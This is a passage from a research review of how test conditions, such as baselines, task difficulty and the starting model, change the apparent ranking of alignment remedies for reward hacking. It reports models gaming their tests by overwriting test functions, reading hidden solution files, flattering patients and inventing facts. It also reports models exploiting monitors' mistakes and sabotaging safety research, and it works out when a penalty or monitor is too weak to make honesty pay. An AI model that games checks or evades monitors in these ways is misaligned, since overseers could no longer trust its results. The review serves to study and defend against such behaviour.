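Here d measures how far the current state departs from a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines:

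- The starting state. The agent pays for any difference from the way things were when the episode began.
- Inaction. The agent pays for any difference from the way things would be now if it had done nothing since the start.
- Stepwise inaction. The agent pays for any difference from the way things would be if it had acted as it did up to the last step and then done nothing. To catch delayed effects, the method also simulates what would happen next in both cases if the agent did nothing more.

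Their preferred measure of distance is *relative reachability*. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 (impossible) to 1. In the discounted version, each extra step lowers R slightly. The distance between the current state s and the baseline b is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

d(s, b) = average over y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it costs more.

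The experiments use small grids, each built to reveal a particular kind of bad behaviour. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. The agent can reach the goal just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Under the starting-state baseline, the customer eating the dish counts as an irreversible change, so the agent knocks it off the belt to avoid the penalty.

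In Vase, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The inaction baseline compares the agent's world with one in which the agent does nothing and the vase breaks. The agent takes the vase off, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt so that the two worlds match again.

In Box, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck for good. The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability, averaged over 20 seeds. Scores are on the designers' measure, which the agent never sees, where 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the bad behaviour.

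| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Inaction | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stepwise inaction | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No penalty at all | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |

The starting-state baseline beats the inaction baseline in Vase and loses to it in Sushi. In both grids, an object on a belt will be lost if the agent does nothing. The designers want the agent to save the vase but let the customer eat the sushi. The starting-state baseline penalises the loss of either object, while the inaction baseline penalises saving either. If a researcher tested only one of these grids, the choice of grid would therefore decide which baseline appeared better.

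In the bottom row, an agent with no penalty does well in Sushi and Vase, so those two grids can show that a penalty causes harm but hardly that it does any good. Only Box shows the benefit of a penalty. A penalty can also pass a test without affecting the agent's choices. A cruder distance measure, which checks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, passes Sushi with the starting-state baseline. The agent can never return to the starting state, whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't favor one action over another.

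Adding a fourth grid, in which the agent can disable its own off switch, reverses the ranking of another pair of designs. Both use the inaction baseline without discounting, but one counts only losses of reachability, as in the formula above, and the other also counts gains. With only losses counted, the agent passes Vase but disables the switch, while with both counted it leaves the switch alone but fails Vase.

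Stepwise inaction passes all three grids in the table, but the result is weaker than it looks. For each penalty and grid, the experimenters tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on the designers' hidden measure, which nobody would have in a real application. Krakovna and colleagues themselves also describe a case in which stepwise inaction should fail. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car looks harmless compared with that, so the agent receives no penalty for it. None of the three grids resembles this case, and if one had, no penalty in the table would have passed them all.

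### Files, histories and time limits

A language-model agent may start with files, an open application, a database or an earlier conversation, and it works under limits on time and computing power. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure what happens when these conditions change. The studies compare models or whole agents rather than alignment techniques. They therefore show how sensitive rankings can be to these conditions, but they do not show that the ranking of alignment techniques, such as remedies for reward hacking, would change.

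*WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart to a relay test. It takes 111 tasks in ten desktop and web applications and creates 500 altered starts, in which some steps are already complete or the software is in an unusual state. In one, the menu the agent needs is already open, so an agent that follows its usual plan clicks the menu and closes it.

The agents scored much lower from the altered starts. Human experts also fell, from about 92% to 84% (calculated from the published percentages), so part of the agents' drop reflects harder tasks. On web tasks, Claude Computer Use led Agent S2 by 71.4% to 52.4% from the default starts, but Agent S2 led by 45.5% to 32.3% from the altered ones. The default scores come from only 21 tasks, of which Claude Computer Use solved 15 and Agent S2 solved 11. Agent S2 also overtook Claude Computer Use on coding and media tasks,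 while the reverse happened on office tasks. Across all applications, Agent S2 led from both the default starts (about 45% to 40%) and the altered ones (about 32% to 20%). There is therefore suggestive evidence of a reversal on web tasks, but none for the benchmark as a whole.

An agent's score also depends on how the start is altered. The best agent, built by Zhao and colleagues, solved 52.1% of the tasks in which some of the work was already done, but 34.1% of those in which it had to take extra steps to recover. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) focuses on the harder kind of start. In many of its 1,216 test cases, the agent takes over a task after a series of wrong actions and is scored on whether it notices the error and whether it still finishes.

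Faulty inputs can also change how models rank. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) removed information, added irrelevant material or introduced errors in one of four places at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the tool descriptions. On a set of professional tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came first of ten models with clean inputs, at 88.0%, and seventh with altered ones, at 47.0%. Kimi-K2.6 fell from 68.0% to 58.4%, so it went from 20 points behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 11 points ahead. There were 25 clean tasks, so the 20-point gap amounts to five tasks. The published scores combine all four kinds of alteration, so they don't isolate the effect of changing the conversation history. On a second benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came fifth with both clean and altered inputs.

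Changes to the files have had smaller effects. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, rewrote software repositories to look different but behave identically. They gave 54 bug-fixing tasks to four models, each in two scaffolds (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files). The share of bugs fixed fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Averaged over the four models, the fall was 1.25 to 3.65 points, depending on the scaffold and benchmark. These average falls were too small to change which scaffold fixed more bugs on either benchmark.

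The models' ranking by points lost depends on the scaffold. On one benchmark, Qwen 3.6-27B was the most robust of the four models in the simpler scaffold, where it lost 0.2 points, and the least robust in the other, where it lost 5.2.

Cosmetic changes seem to matter even less. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), they moved Claude's success rate from 70.2% to 67.5%, GPT-5's from 57.6% to 56.1% and Kimi's from 50.8% to 51.6%. The order stayed the same. Shifts of this size are hard to tell from chance in a single run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores on a popular coding benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points when nothing was changed between runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also finds that most models handle changes to the environment well, and that rewording the instructions causes more trouble.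 Its tests leave out some changes that agents meet in practice, such as a reorganised database.

Resource limits are also part of the starting conditions, and they may affect some models more than others. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, the developers recalibrated time, memory and processing power and gave every task an eight-hour limit. Frontier models now rarely or never run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, so a tighter limit would presumably hurt Sonnet 5 more than Opus 5. The developers require a full rerun whenever the resources change, but they don't report how much the old limits affected scores or ranks.

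For alignment, the most relevant measurements concern what an agent does without a clear task. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) gave ten models the same instructions, such as "Do what you want," in a nearly empty workspace and in four workspaces filled with the records of a public service, such as a hospital's staffing tables. The models ranked similarly in the two kinds of workspace by how often they produced any work (a Spearman correlation of 0.79). Their rankings by whether they read the available records were almost unrelated (0.19), although the nearly empty workspace had only two files to read.

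They also counted the turns in which a model tested the limits of what the system allowed. With the same models and instructions, these turns fell from 0.87 per run in the nearly empty workspace to 0.34 in the one with real material, so an evaluator who used the nearly empty workspace would have measured about two and a half times as much of this behaviour. Most of these turns involved reasoning about blocked software rather than attempts to escape.

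## Setting the difficulty of the tasks

Two laboratories can use the same environment and loophole and still run different comparisons if one gives the model problems it usually solves and the other gives it problems it usually fails. For language models, researchers measure difficulty by the solve rate, the share of the model's attempts that succeed before training. Difficulty limits how far apart two techniques can score and changes how much a model gains by cheating.

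### Floors and ceilings

Two techniques' percentage scores can't differ much when both are near 0 or 100. Suppose the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are always 2.7 times as high with technique A as with technique B. The table shows the average results expected from a test with 200 tasks per technique.

| Tasks | B succeeds | A succeeds | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
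|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 points | 1.2 |
| Middling | 50% | 73% | 23 points | 4.9 |
| Very easy | 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 points | 0.8 |

A has the same advantage in every row, but it would show up only on the tasks of medium difficulty. Statisticians call the problem in the first row a floor effect and the one in the last row a ceiling effect. Both make A and B appear tied even though A is better, but neither can put B ahead except by chance.

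Hack rates can also start too low or too high for a useful comparison. Techniques tie when there is no hacking to prevent, and a test in which every run already hacks can't detect a technique that makes hacking worse. Wong and colleagues also wanted task performance to start well below its maximum, to leave room for training to improve it, so they removed the coding problems that their model solved in all 16 trial attempts.

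Tasks of medium difficulty are best for detecting differences, which is why Ndzomga's cheaper benchmarks keep only those. But if a technique has an advantage only on such tasks, a test made up of them will overstate how often that technique is the better choice.

### Cheating on harder tasks

Harder tasks lead to more cheating even when no training rewards it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, five models played three puzzles at five levels of difficulty, and could cheat by reading a hidden solution file or exploiting a bug in the game's code. To make the puzzles harder, the experimenters allowed fewer guesses in Wordle, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. For most combinations of model and puzzle, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Each model played each puzzle only ten times per level, so the individual rates are rough.

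In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause of hacking inside the models. Using everyday stories that contained no hacking, they found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going. On hard or impossible coding tasks, activity along this direction rose in the turns before a hack. Subtracting a moderate amount of it reduced cheating in Qwen3.6-27B, but subtracting more led the agent to interpret failing tests as passing. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal distinguished hacking runs from honest successes but not from honest failures, so in that model it may track failure rather than cheating. The signal would be weak on easy tasks, so a test on those tasks would probably underrate a remedy based on it.

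The link between difficulty and cheating also complicates comparisons between models. *EvilGenie* (2025), a coding benchmark for reward hacking, found that models with higher solve rates generally hacked less, but it can't rule out that these models hack on harder tasks than the ones it used. A low solve rate on a problem can also mean that the problem is faulty. Hacking was far more common on ambiguous problems, whose tests reject some answers that could count as correct.

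Harder tasks can also reduce hacking if they make the hack itself more difficult. Khalifa and colleagues took models trained on their arithmetic puzzles and tested them on two sets of coding problems. Every model had a lower hack rate on LeetCode, the harder set, than on HumanEval. The highest rate on LeetCode was 14%.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) varied only the difficulty of cheating. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the answer, either directly ("12") or as a calculation ("3×3+3"). The model learned more slowly with the more complex hints, but it ended close to the maximum reward with every version. A comparison that stopped early would therefore have made the complex hints look safer than they were.

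A 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the trained model's written reasoning caught the cheating when the hint needed several steps, but missed it when the hint was direct. Anyone who tested this kind of monitor only with complex hints would overestimate how well it works.

### Coding problems at three levels of difficulty

Wong and colleagues tested how the difficulty of the training data affects hacking by training Qwen3-4B in their coding environment with the overwritable test function. They built three training sets of 992 problems each from the medium and hard problems on LeetCode, a programming practice site.

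- The hard set contains only problems that the model failed at least once in 16 attempts. The starting solve rate is 20%.
- The medium set is a random sample of all the problems, with a starting solve rate of 38%.
- The easy set contains the 992 problems with the highest solve rates, and the average is 49%.

The model fails about half of its attempts even on the easy set. Every run lasted 400 steps and used the same test problems, and each condition had ten seeds.

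Without any intervention, the models hacked in all ten runs on the hard set and in six of ten on the easy set. That difference alone is weak evidence (Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.09), but the other measurements make it more convincing. On the easy set, hacking began about 70 steps later (p < 0.001), and the models' coding performance after training was about 4 points higher (p = 0.03).

Easier data also reduced hacking when a monitor penalised suspected hacks. Wong and colleagues tested two kinds of monitor: a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and a judge (a second language model that reads its answers).

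The easy set might only have delayed the hacking, so the researchers extended those runs from 400 to 800 steps. Hack rates and performance hardly changed. They didn't extend the other runs, because of the cost.

Easier data helped both with and without a monitor, so these results don't show a rank reversal. But the effect of the data is large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a technique. Most runs on the hard set still hacked despite a simple monitor, while four in ten runs on the easy set stayed honest with no monitor. A laboratory that tested a new technique on easy problems and compared its result with published figures for hard ones could credit the technique with an improvement that came from the easier problems.

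### When an honest attempt pays

The rewards in the coding environment may explain why a monitor might work on one set of problems and fail on another. The calculation below is original to this report and uses Wong and colleagues' rewards.

A correct solution earns 3 and code that compiles earns 0.5. The monitor subtracts 3 whenever it fires. Let q be its accuracy, so that it flags a hack with probability q and wrongly flags an honest attempt with probability 1 − q. Let s be the solve rate, and assume that all code compiles and every hack passes the tests. The average rewards are then

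honest attempt = 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − q)

hack = 3.5 − 3q.

With a solve rate of 0.35 and an accuracy of 0.9, an honest attempt is worth 1.25 and a hack 0.8. Wong and colleagues report the same two values, taking 35% as the average solve rate at the point where hacking breaks out. (They describe the false alarms as falling on 10% of correct attempts, but the figure of 1.25 requires them to fall on 10% of all honest attempts.)

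An honest attempt is worth more than a hack when

s > 2(1 − q).

The less accurate the monitor, the easier the problems must be. The table shows how this rule applies to the three training sets at their starting solve rates.

| Monitor accuracy | Solve rate needed | Hard set (20%) | Medium set (38%) | Easy set (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Above 20% | Break-even | Honesty pays | Honesty pays |
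| 80% | Above 40% | Hacking pays | Hacking pays | Honesty pays |
| 70% | Above 60% | Hacking pays | Hacking pays | Hacking pays |

An 80%-accurate monitor would pass a test on the easy set and fail on the other two. A 90%-accurate monitor would clearly beat it on the medium set. The two would tie on the easy set, where both are accurate enough, and on problems with a solve rate of 10%, where both are too inaccurate.

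Real monitors don't make both kinds of error equally often. If a monitor flags a share r of hacks and a share f of honest attempts, the condition becomes

s > 1 − (r − f).

Before training, Kimi K2.5 as a judge flagged 87.1% of hacks and 4.7% of other responses, so honesty should earn more reward than hacking when the solve rate is above about 18%. Qwen3 235B flagged 67.3% and 3.5%, so its threshold is about 36%. By this calculation, Kimi would beat Qwen on the hard set and tie with it on the other two. In this simple model, changing the difficulty can make the judges tie but can't put Qwen ahead, because the judge with the larger gap between its two flag rates always has the lower threshold.

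### What the calculation leaves out

The break-even rule doesn't explain the difference between the hard and easy sets when there is no monitor. In that case a hack is worth 3.5 and an honest attempt is worth 0.5 + 3s, where s is the solve rate, so hacking is worth more at any solve rate below 100%. Under the rule, all ten unmonitored runs on the easy set should have hacked, but four didn't.

The difficulty of the problems should affect how readily the model learns to hack in the first place. Wong and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, an algorithm that compares 16 answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one of the 16 is a hack. If the other 15 compile but fail the tests, the hack's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, and the algorithm reinforces it strongly. If seven of the others are correct, the hack's reward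 is only 1 standard deviation above. If all the others are correct, its reward equals the average and it isn't reinforced. Easier problems should therefore make an early hack less likely to spread, which agrees with Wong and colleagues' suggestion that correct answers during training hold hacking back.

The solve rate changes during training and differs between problems. On the hard set it starts at 20% and rises as the model learns, so a 90%-accurate monitor that initially makes honesty only as rewarding as hacking could succeed later. Even the 20% is uncertain, since the rule that Wong and colleagues use to detect collapsed runs implies a starting rate of about 12%. A model that could recognise the problems it can't solve would gain most by hacking those and answering the others honestly, even if honesty earns more reward on average.

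The calculation also assumes that a monitor's mistakes are random and its accuracy stays the same. Real monitors make systematic mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them during training. Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were almost equally accurate as judges, and the formula gives them almost the same threshold. But models trained against GLM solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen.

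Some responses overwrite the test function but also solve the problem, and Wong and colleagues don't count these as hacks. In one experiment, they used perfect labels to discard every true hack from training, but four of ten runs still ended up hacking. The correct responses that overwrote the tests had stayed in the training data and kept reinforcing this behavior.

Finally, the formula applies only to penalties, so it doesn't cover methods such as inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions during training but not the rewards.

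### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues also tested easier data in two environments with different loopholes. In medical chat, the model answers a patient whose suggested diagnosis is wrong half the time. An answer that agrees with a physician's reference answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5. The hack is sycophancy, or going along with the patient's mistake. The starting solve rate is 25% on the standard training set and 56% on the easier one.

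In the biography environment, the model writes a paragraph about a well-known person. The reward combines the number of facts, the share that are true, and the quality of the writing. The loophole doubles the weight on the number of facts, and the model exploits it by making facts up. A biography has no solve rate, so Wong and colleagues measured difficulty by the average reward before training. They replaced 500 of the 1,496 subjects with easier ones, which raised the average from 1.28 to 1.53.

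In both environments, they compared a simple monitor with an improved set-up that used easier data and a more sensitive monitor. The improved judge was also a more capable model. With the improved probe, they removed flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. The table shows the change in the hack rate compared with no monitor.

| Environment and monitor | Simple set-up | Improved set-up |
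|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

They then undid the changes one at a time to see how much each contributed. In medical chat, every change helped. In the biography environment, the probe would have done slightly better without the easier data, and also without discarding flagged answers. These differences were small, so they are better evidence that the two changes didn't help there than that they did harm.

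The rewards offer a possible explanation for the easier data. When a patient suggests a wrong diagnosis, agreeing earns 0.5 and an honest attempt earns s on average, so honesty pays once the solve rate is above 50%. The standard medical set is well below that and the easier set just above it. (This assumes that the model can tell when the patient is wrong. If it can't, always agreeing earns 0.75 on average.)

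In the biography environment, unmonitored models that hacked averaged a reward of 2.42, compared with 1.64 for models trained with the best judge. Easier subjects raised the starting reward by only 0.25 on the scale without the doubled weight, which is probably too little to make honest writing competitive.

Discarding the answers the probe flagged would have left most of the biography hacks in the data, because the probe recognised only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

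Wong and colleagues made a stronger claim in an earlier abstract for the ICML conference, where they reported that improved monitors cut hacking from 70–100% of runs to none. In the November 2026 version, they report that some interventions reduced hacking to pre-training levels, but that no method fully removed it without some loss of performance.

### Preference training and the size of the model

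Many alignment techniques train a model on pairs of answers, one of which a person or another model preferred. Direct alignment algorithms, of which DPO (direct preference optimization) is the best known, learn from these pairs without first training a separate model to predict rewards. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of these algorithms after giving each the same preliminary training and tuning its settings separately.

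Four of the methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are *pairwise*, meaning they learn only from the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) are *pointwise*, meaning they raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately. The table gives each group's average win rate, calculated from the published results. The judge compares summaries with reference summaries, and compares answers to general instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, adjusting for length.

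| Model and task | Pairwise methods | Pointwise methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, summaries of Reddit posts | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3B, general instructions | 11.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama 8B, general instructions | 27.7% | 22.6% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues describe the summaries as easy for the 3B model, general instructions as very hard for it, and the same instructions as moderately hard for the 8B model. With the 8B model, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, only this one gives so large a lead (p = 1/70, or 0.014). Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one with Mistral 7B. The 3B results on general instructions are more mixed than the table suggests, because the pairwise methods led significantly on two of four measures.

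APO-Zero and ORPO were tied on the easy task, summarization, but ORPO had a real lead on the harder one. APO-Zero came first on the summaries with 92.6%, ahead of ORPO with 90.2%, but the test had only 500 examples, so the standard error of that 2.4-point gap is about 1.8 points. On the harder task, with the 8B model, ORPO came first and led APO-Zero by 5 points.

The proposed explanation is that pointwise methods have more to learn. Write r₁ for the score of the preferred answer and r₂ for the score of the rejected one. A pairwise loss depends only on r₁ − r₂, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. The loss for ASFT, a pointwise method, is

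−log σ(r₁) − log σ(−r₂),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose the scores are 4 and 2, so the model already has the answers in the right order. If both scores rise by a small amount, the loss rises by σ(4) + σ(2) − 1, or about 0.86, times that amount. Training therefore pushes towards lower scores for both answers, although this does nothing for their order. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, this extra work takes up capacity that the model could spend on harder pairs. A small model lacks the capacity to do it at all, and a model with capacity to spare can do it and still learn the harder pairs. The cost shows only in between.

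The experimenters tested the idea with tiny neural networks that learned to rank pairs of numbers, using 1,000 seeds per condition. In half the prompts, they added the same constant to both numbers. The results overlapped when the network had one hidden unit, the pairwise methods did better with three, and all the methods converged with more than four. Without the added constant, the methods were equally accurate at every size.

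This toy experiment is better evidence for the role of capacity than the results from real models, where the task and the model vary but nobody measured difficulty separately. General instructions count as "very hard" for the 3B model partly because the methods score alike there. The real results also never show the gap closing again as the model grows on a fixed task. On mathematics problems, the two groups were comparable with a 7B Qwen model and separated with a 14B one, so seeing them converge would require a still larger model. The real results do show that a laboratory that tested only the 3B model could have concluded that the choice of method hardly matters, and missed a 5-point gap at 8B.

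### Examples that are too hard to learn from

Difficulty also varies within a set of preference pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured it by training DPO models on half of the data and calculating their loss on the other half. They repeated the split three times and averaged the results. The models still get a high-loss pair wrong, or barely get it right, after learning from similar examples. Models with different seeds and training samples learned the pairs in much the same order, which suggests that some pairs really are harder than others.

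Leaving out the hardest preference pairs improved DPO with four models on two datasets. Presenting the remaining pairs from easiest to hardest added little further benefit.

Gao and colleagues concluded that the hard pairs were beyond the models' capacity rather than mislabelled. They tested for mislabelling by swapping the labels on the hardest 40%, and performance still fell when training reached those pairs. Larger models handled more of the hard pairs. The best share of the data to keep, starting with the easiest, was 64% for a 3B Qwen model and 81% for a 14B one. These figures are approximate because they are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model. The same dataset can therefore contain too many hard examples for a small model and about the right number for a larger one.

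Filtering the data also moved DPO past its rivals. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length.

| Method and training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| SimPO, all pairs | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| WPO, all pairs | 24.4% | 23.1% |
| DPO, easiest half | 27.1% | 24.9% |

DPO trails two of its variants, SimPO and WPO, by at least 3.8 points when trained on all the pairs, but leads both when trained on only the easiest half. Part of this lead may come from tuning, because Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off after experiments on the same test prompts, although with a different judge. More importantly, they trained only DPO on the easiest half. SimPO and WPO might improve just as much with the same data, and DPO would then still be third.

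## Choosing the model from which training starts

The same problem can be easy for one model and hard for another, so the difficulty of a test depends on the starting model. That model also has knowledge and habits from its earlier training, which can change how well an alignment technique seems to work. For instance, it may have seen examples of cheating or memorised the answers to a benchmark.

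### Cheating learned from a few examples

Before reinforcement learning, laboratories often put a model through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate worked examples, usually written by a stronger model. Khalifa and colleagues found that a few bad examples at this stage can determine whether the model later cheats.

The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions to their arithmetic puzzles from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find an answer, although nobody had asked it to cheat. These solutions passed the rewritten test, so the filter kept them. They made up about 1.2% of the data, or roughly 190 examples.

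Six of the eight models had not learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. After fine-tuning on this data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hack rates of 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. A researcher testing remedies would therefore find plenty of hacking to prevent in the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but almost none in the original or in the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

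In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama-3.2-3B then hacked about 80% of the time at all three levels. The 5% set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the original data, yet the model hacked less than 20% of the time after training on the original data. The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number, at least for this model. But the original data also contained about eight times as many honest solutions, and training on those extra solutions may have made the model less likely to hack.

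Fine-tuning may also shape how a model cheats. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test so that it would pass, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack without any fine-tuning, never touched the test. It changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. Making the test file read-only would block the 7B model's hack and leave the 3B model's hack untouched, so the same safeguard could look excellent or useless depending on the model. (The models also differ in size, so the examples may not be the whole reason.)

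### Filtering the examples or penalising the hack

Khalifa and colleagues then compared remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Three of them start from the model that had already seen the hacks:

- Warnings in the prompt not to change the test, in a mild and a strict version.
- Penalties. A hack earns 1 − p instead of 1, where p is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.
- Inoculation prompting. During training, the prompt describes the loophole and tells the model that using it will make the test pass. The experimenters remove this text when they test the model.

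The fourth remedy removes every hack from the examples before fine-tuning and then runs the same reinforcement learning. All four remedies brought the hack rate below 20% and differ little on that measure, but they differ clearly in true reward, which counts only puzzles solved honestly.

| Remedy | True reward during training |
|---|---|
| Strict warning | Fell to zero |
| Mild warning | Levelled off near 0.40 |
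| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalties | Recovered and kept rising |
| Filtered examples | Reached about 0.78, the highest |

Filtering performs best, but partly because it starts from a model that hasn't learned to cheat, while the other remedies have to correct one that has. It also works only if the model learned to hack from examples that the laboratory still has and can check. Qwen2.5-3B learned to hack without such examples, so there would have been nothing to filter, and penalties might well have performed best. Khalifa and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

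As with the monitors in the coding environment, a penalty also makes honesty more rewarding than hacking only if the starting model solves enough problems. If a detector catches every hack, the solve rate has to be above 1 − p, where p is the penalty. This threshold is a quarter with the largest penalty and three-quarters with the smallest, so a weak model could keep hacking under a penalty that works on a strong one. The threshold is only a rough guide, because even the smallest penalty brought hacking below 20% in the experiment, although larger penalties reduced it further.

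Penalising hacks on the puzzles also reduced cheating on other coding problems, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. The paper does not report the number of seeds, so the ranking of remedies with similar results, such as the mild warning and inoculation prompting, is uncertain.

### Four models, one order

Changing the starting model doesn't always change the ranking of techniques. *From Rebound to Remedy* compares remedies on Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B in a coding environment where the model can rewrite the function that runs the tests. Neither model needed examples or hints to start hacking.

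Both went through the same three phases with all five seeds. At first they rewrote the tests but included checks that their own code failed. After about ten steps they tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always pass.

When the experimenters used easier problems, Phi-4-mini solved enough of them to carry on honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and returned to hacking. A remedy tested on those problems would have had hacking to prevent in Llama but little or none in Phi. Wong and colleagues used only one model for the difficulty experiments in their coding environment, so they couldn't have seen a difference like this.

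The main comparison uses medium and hard problems. Three of the four remedies rely on a "shortcut" direction in the model's internal activity, which the researchers found by comparing pairs of everyday sentences with and without an illegitimate shortcut:

- Suppression removes activity along this direction while the model writes its answer.
- The additive penalty subtracts an amount from the reward of any answer that scores above its group's average on the direction.
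- The multiplicative penalty scales that reward down instead.

The fourth remedy is a penalty from a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, that reads the answer. The table gives the hack rate after training with the loophole open. The two Qwen3 models, which had already been through reinforcement learning, were used to check only some of the remedies.

| Remedy | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
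|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 78.9% | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Suppression | 72.3% | 53.4% | – | – |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 47.8% | 47.9% | 44.0% |
| Judge | 31.6% | 23.6% | – | – |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 15.1% | 18.1% | 16.0% |

The remedies rank in the same order on every model, and the proportion of the original hacking each one leaves barely depends on the model. The judge leaves 32% on Phi and 30% on Llama, and suppression leaves 72% on Phi and 68% on Llama.

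The formulas suggest why. A successful hack earns 3.5, the same as in Wong and colleagues' coding environment. Let z be how many standard deviations an answer scores above its group's average on the shortcut direction. For positive z, the penalised rewards are

additive: reward − αz

multiplicative: reward × (1 − ασ(z)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and α sets the strength. With α = 2, the value in the main experiments, a hack with z = 1 earns 1.5 under the additive penalty and −1.6 under the multiplicative one. An honest attempt that compiles but fails earns 0.5 if it escapes the penalty. So the additive penalty still leaves that hack worth more than an honest failure, and the multiplicative penalty doesn't. This holds for any model in which the direction picks out hacks.

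The strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of model. With α = 1, the same hack would earn 0.9 under the multiplicative penalty, again more than an honest failure. Phi's hack rate at that setting was 84%, higher than under any of the rival remedies in the table. The researchers chose α = 2 from tests on Phi, and it also worked on the other three models.

When the models train without the loophole and can use it only in the final test, the five conditions rank in exactly opposite orders on Phi and Llama. On Phi, the untreated model hacks least (2.5%), followed by the multiplicative penalty, the judge, the additive penalty and suppression (5.3%). On Llama, the rates run from 1.0% with suppression to 1.9% with no treatment. Two random orders of five would be exact opposites only once in 120 tries, so this may not be pure chance. But the results have no error bars, and the gaps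 between best and worst are 2.8 points on Phi and 0.9 on Llama, compared with 75 and 64 points when the loophole is open during training. The smaller differences are therefore not a good basis for choosing a remedy.

### Inoculation prompting from study to study

Inoculation prompting has had more varied results. Developers may use the training prompt to request the unwanted behaviour or to describe it as acceptable. A model that hacks with permission isn't disobeying anyone, so the training should be less likely to make it disobedient in general. It may also learn to hack only when given permission.

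These are separate benefits, and the studies don't all measure both. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny recount in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) that models in this study that learned to hack coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Inoculation prompting prevented this more reliably than the other remedies MacDiarmid and colleagues tried, although the models still hacked the coding tasks.

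Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five runs per condition. Inoculated models learned to hack, but they scored about as low on tests of misalignment as models that never learned to hack. Another replication, which Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models it tested.

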